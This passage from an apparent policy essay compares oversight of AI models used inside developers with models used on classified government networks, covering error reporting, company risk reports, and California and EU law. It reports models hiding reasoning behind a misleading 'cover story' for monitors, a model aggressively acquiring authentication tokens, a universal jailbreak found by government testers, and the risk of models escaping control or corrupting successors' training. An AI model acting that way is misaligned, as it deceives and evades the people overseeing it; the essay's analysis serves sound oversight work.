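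Classified use could produce more user feedback than use inside the developer, even if less of it reaches the developer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model makes a certain kind of mistake 100 times inside the developer and 1,000 times in agencies, and users in both places notice one in five.

| | Inside the developer | In agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Noticed by users | 20 | 200 |
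| Found by searching the logs | 40 | 0 |
| Known to the developer | 60 | 4 |

The last row assumes that a log search finds half of the mistakes the company's staff missed, and that agencies report 2% of the mistakes their users notice to the developer. Agencies would know of more than three times as many mistakes as the developer found in its own offices, but the developer would hear of only four of them. The agencies could do much better by searching their own logs or sending the developer more reports.

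Incentives could widen this difference. Staff at an AI company who report a fault may have a better model a few weeks later, and finding faults is part of some people's jobs. An analyst using a classified system would usually have to do more paperwork to report a fault and wait longer for a better model.

People inside AI companies can also warn the public at less risk. An employee who talks to a reporter may lose a job or face a lawsuit, but a cleared official who disclosed how a model behaved on a secret network could go to prison. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates about unreleased models at the two companies. Some said that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The accounts are anonymous and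 include no rates or transcripts, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

### What companies disclose about internal use

Companies now publish much more about internal use than they did when Stix and colleagues wrote. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic said it expected to publish a report on its models and safeguards every three to six months.

The August report described "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release. Staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and agent work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several process failures that the company disclosed. In one, unmonitored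 agents without the usual restrictions had access to sensitive resources.

No agency has published anything comparable about a model in classified use. Without the report, outsiders might not have known that Model 2 existed or that the company's own rules had failed. But Anthropic decided what to investigate and how to describe it. It also removed some passages from the public version of its April report on Mythos Preview because they might help people misuse the model or reveal commercial secrets. Its staff and some outside reviewers could see the full text and comment on whether the cuts were justified. Since late April, a trust that helps govern the company has had the power to request an outside review of the Risk Reports.

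Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more specific facts, including how long models work without human direction and the share of changes to frontier models' training code that human experts review. Agencies could usefully disclose similar facts, such as the share of AI-generated summaries that somebody checks against the original reports. This single percentage would reveal nothing about whose messages the agency intercepts.

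### What California and the European Union require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, explicitly covers internal use. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

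Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. The summaries and incident reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about the incidents each year.

These duties apply only to catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that discovered its internal model invents sources every day would not have to tell the state. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the framework must cover models a company uses "extensively", but the law doesn't define the word or require independent verification of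 what the company reports. New York's RAISE Act, as they describe it, has similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following it is complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that follows the code must write a report on each of its most capable models, describing among other things how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also assess the most serious risks throughout the model's life, and continue developing or using the model only if it finds those risks acceptable.

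It is less certain that any of this applies to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper say the detailed report is due when a company puts a model on the market. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls the Act's coverage of internal use an open question. He thinks the Act could well apply, partly because it covers AI systems that a developer supplies "for own use" in the EU. But it exempts systems and models made and used solely for scientific research and development. A company that used its strongest model only for AI research might claim that exemption.

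### Whether anything equivalent covers classified use

Part of the California law applies when a company supplies a model to an agency. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, and an agency is a third party. The company must therefore publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions before supplying a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also include a summary of the catastrophic risks. Neither requirement applies to a model that only the company's own staff use, so in this respect the law requires more public disclosure about classified use than about internal use.

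After that, the protection becomes much weaker:

1. The quarterly summaries cover the developer's internal use, and the law requires no equivalent for a customer's use.
2. The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. Anthropic may never discover an incident involving Claude Gov.
3. Deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident if it is directed at the developer and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If a model deceives an intelligence agency instead, the developer has to report it only if it also meets another part of the definition, for example by causing a death.
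4. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government".
5. The developer can remove information from its published documents to protect national security, and the law gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

The exception for lawful government activity may be narrower than it sounds. It presumably covers a lawful air strike planned with a model's help. It is less clear whether it covers a model escaping an agency's control during lawful work, since the agency didn't authorise what the model did. Even if a court decided that it doesn't, someone would still have to tell the developer about the escape.

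The EU's national security exclusion leaves much the same gap. In the US, no public rule fills it now that the 2024 framework is almost certainly no longer in effect, though an unpublished policy might.

Secrecy is a poor reason for classified use to lack similar reporting. California already keeps companies' summaries confidential and limits them to officials who need to see them. An agency could send its inspector general and the intelligence committees a quarterly summary on the same terms. The summary should cover ordinary errors as well as catastrophes, because ordinary errors are probably more common in analysts' work.

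### An unreleased model in both settings

For a time, Mythos Preview was used inside Anthropic and in government, but not by the public. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic's staff had the model for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The NSA was reportedly using it soon after the announcement, as were the partners in Project Glasswing.

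Developers can pass information to agencies. The long public report on Mythos Preview is one example, and Claude Opus 4.6 provides another. During internal trials, Anthropic saw Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, which work like temporary passwords, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. An agency that read this could limit the passwords a model can reach and search its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's analysis was also relevant to agencies because it considered what might happen if AI developers or governments relied on models to write large amounts of critical code.

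Developers also get information from government, but the best evidence of this comes from testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built a system that produced a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request. Anthropic used the finding to improve the safeguards. Unlike an analyst trying to finish a briefing, the testers had the job of finding weaknesses and an arrangement for reporting them. Feedback from government customers helped shape Claude Gov, but Anthropic has not published an example of an error in classified use that led it to correct a model.

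Better communication would help both sides, because each could find faults that the other can't. Suppose analysts told Anthropic, in unclassified terms, that a model invents a report number whenever a document lacks its first page. Without seeing any secret reports, Anthropic could search its own logs for documents with missing pages, measure how often the model invents something, and use those cases to train the next version. If Anthropic found the fault first, it could tell the agency which summaries to recheck.

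Faults can also pass unnoticed from a company's internal use of AI to an agency's classified use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model doing AI research could corrupt its successor's training data or manipulate safety research. The company might then deliver the faulty successor to an agency. A model on an isolated network has no comparable way to affect its developer's next model. An agency should therefore want to know how its supplier uses AI internally, even if the supplier has no access to the agency's own systems.

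This combined case could become more common. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the companies made an exception for national security agencies, the agencies' analysts would be among the very few outsiders using the models. Their reports would matter much more to the developer than reports on Claude Gov do, because millions of people use models closely related to Claude Gov and can find many of the same faults.
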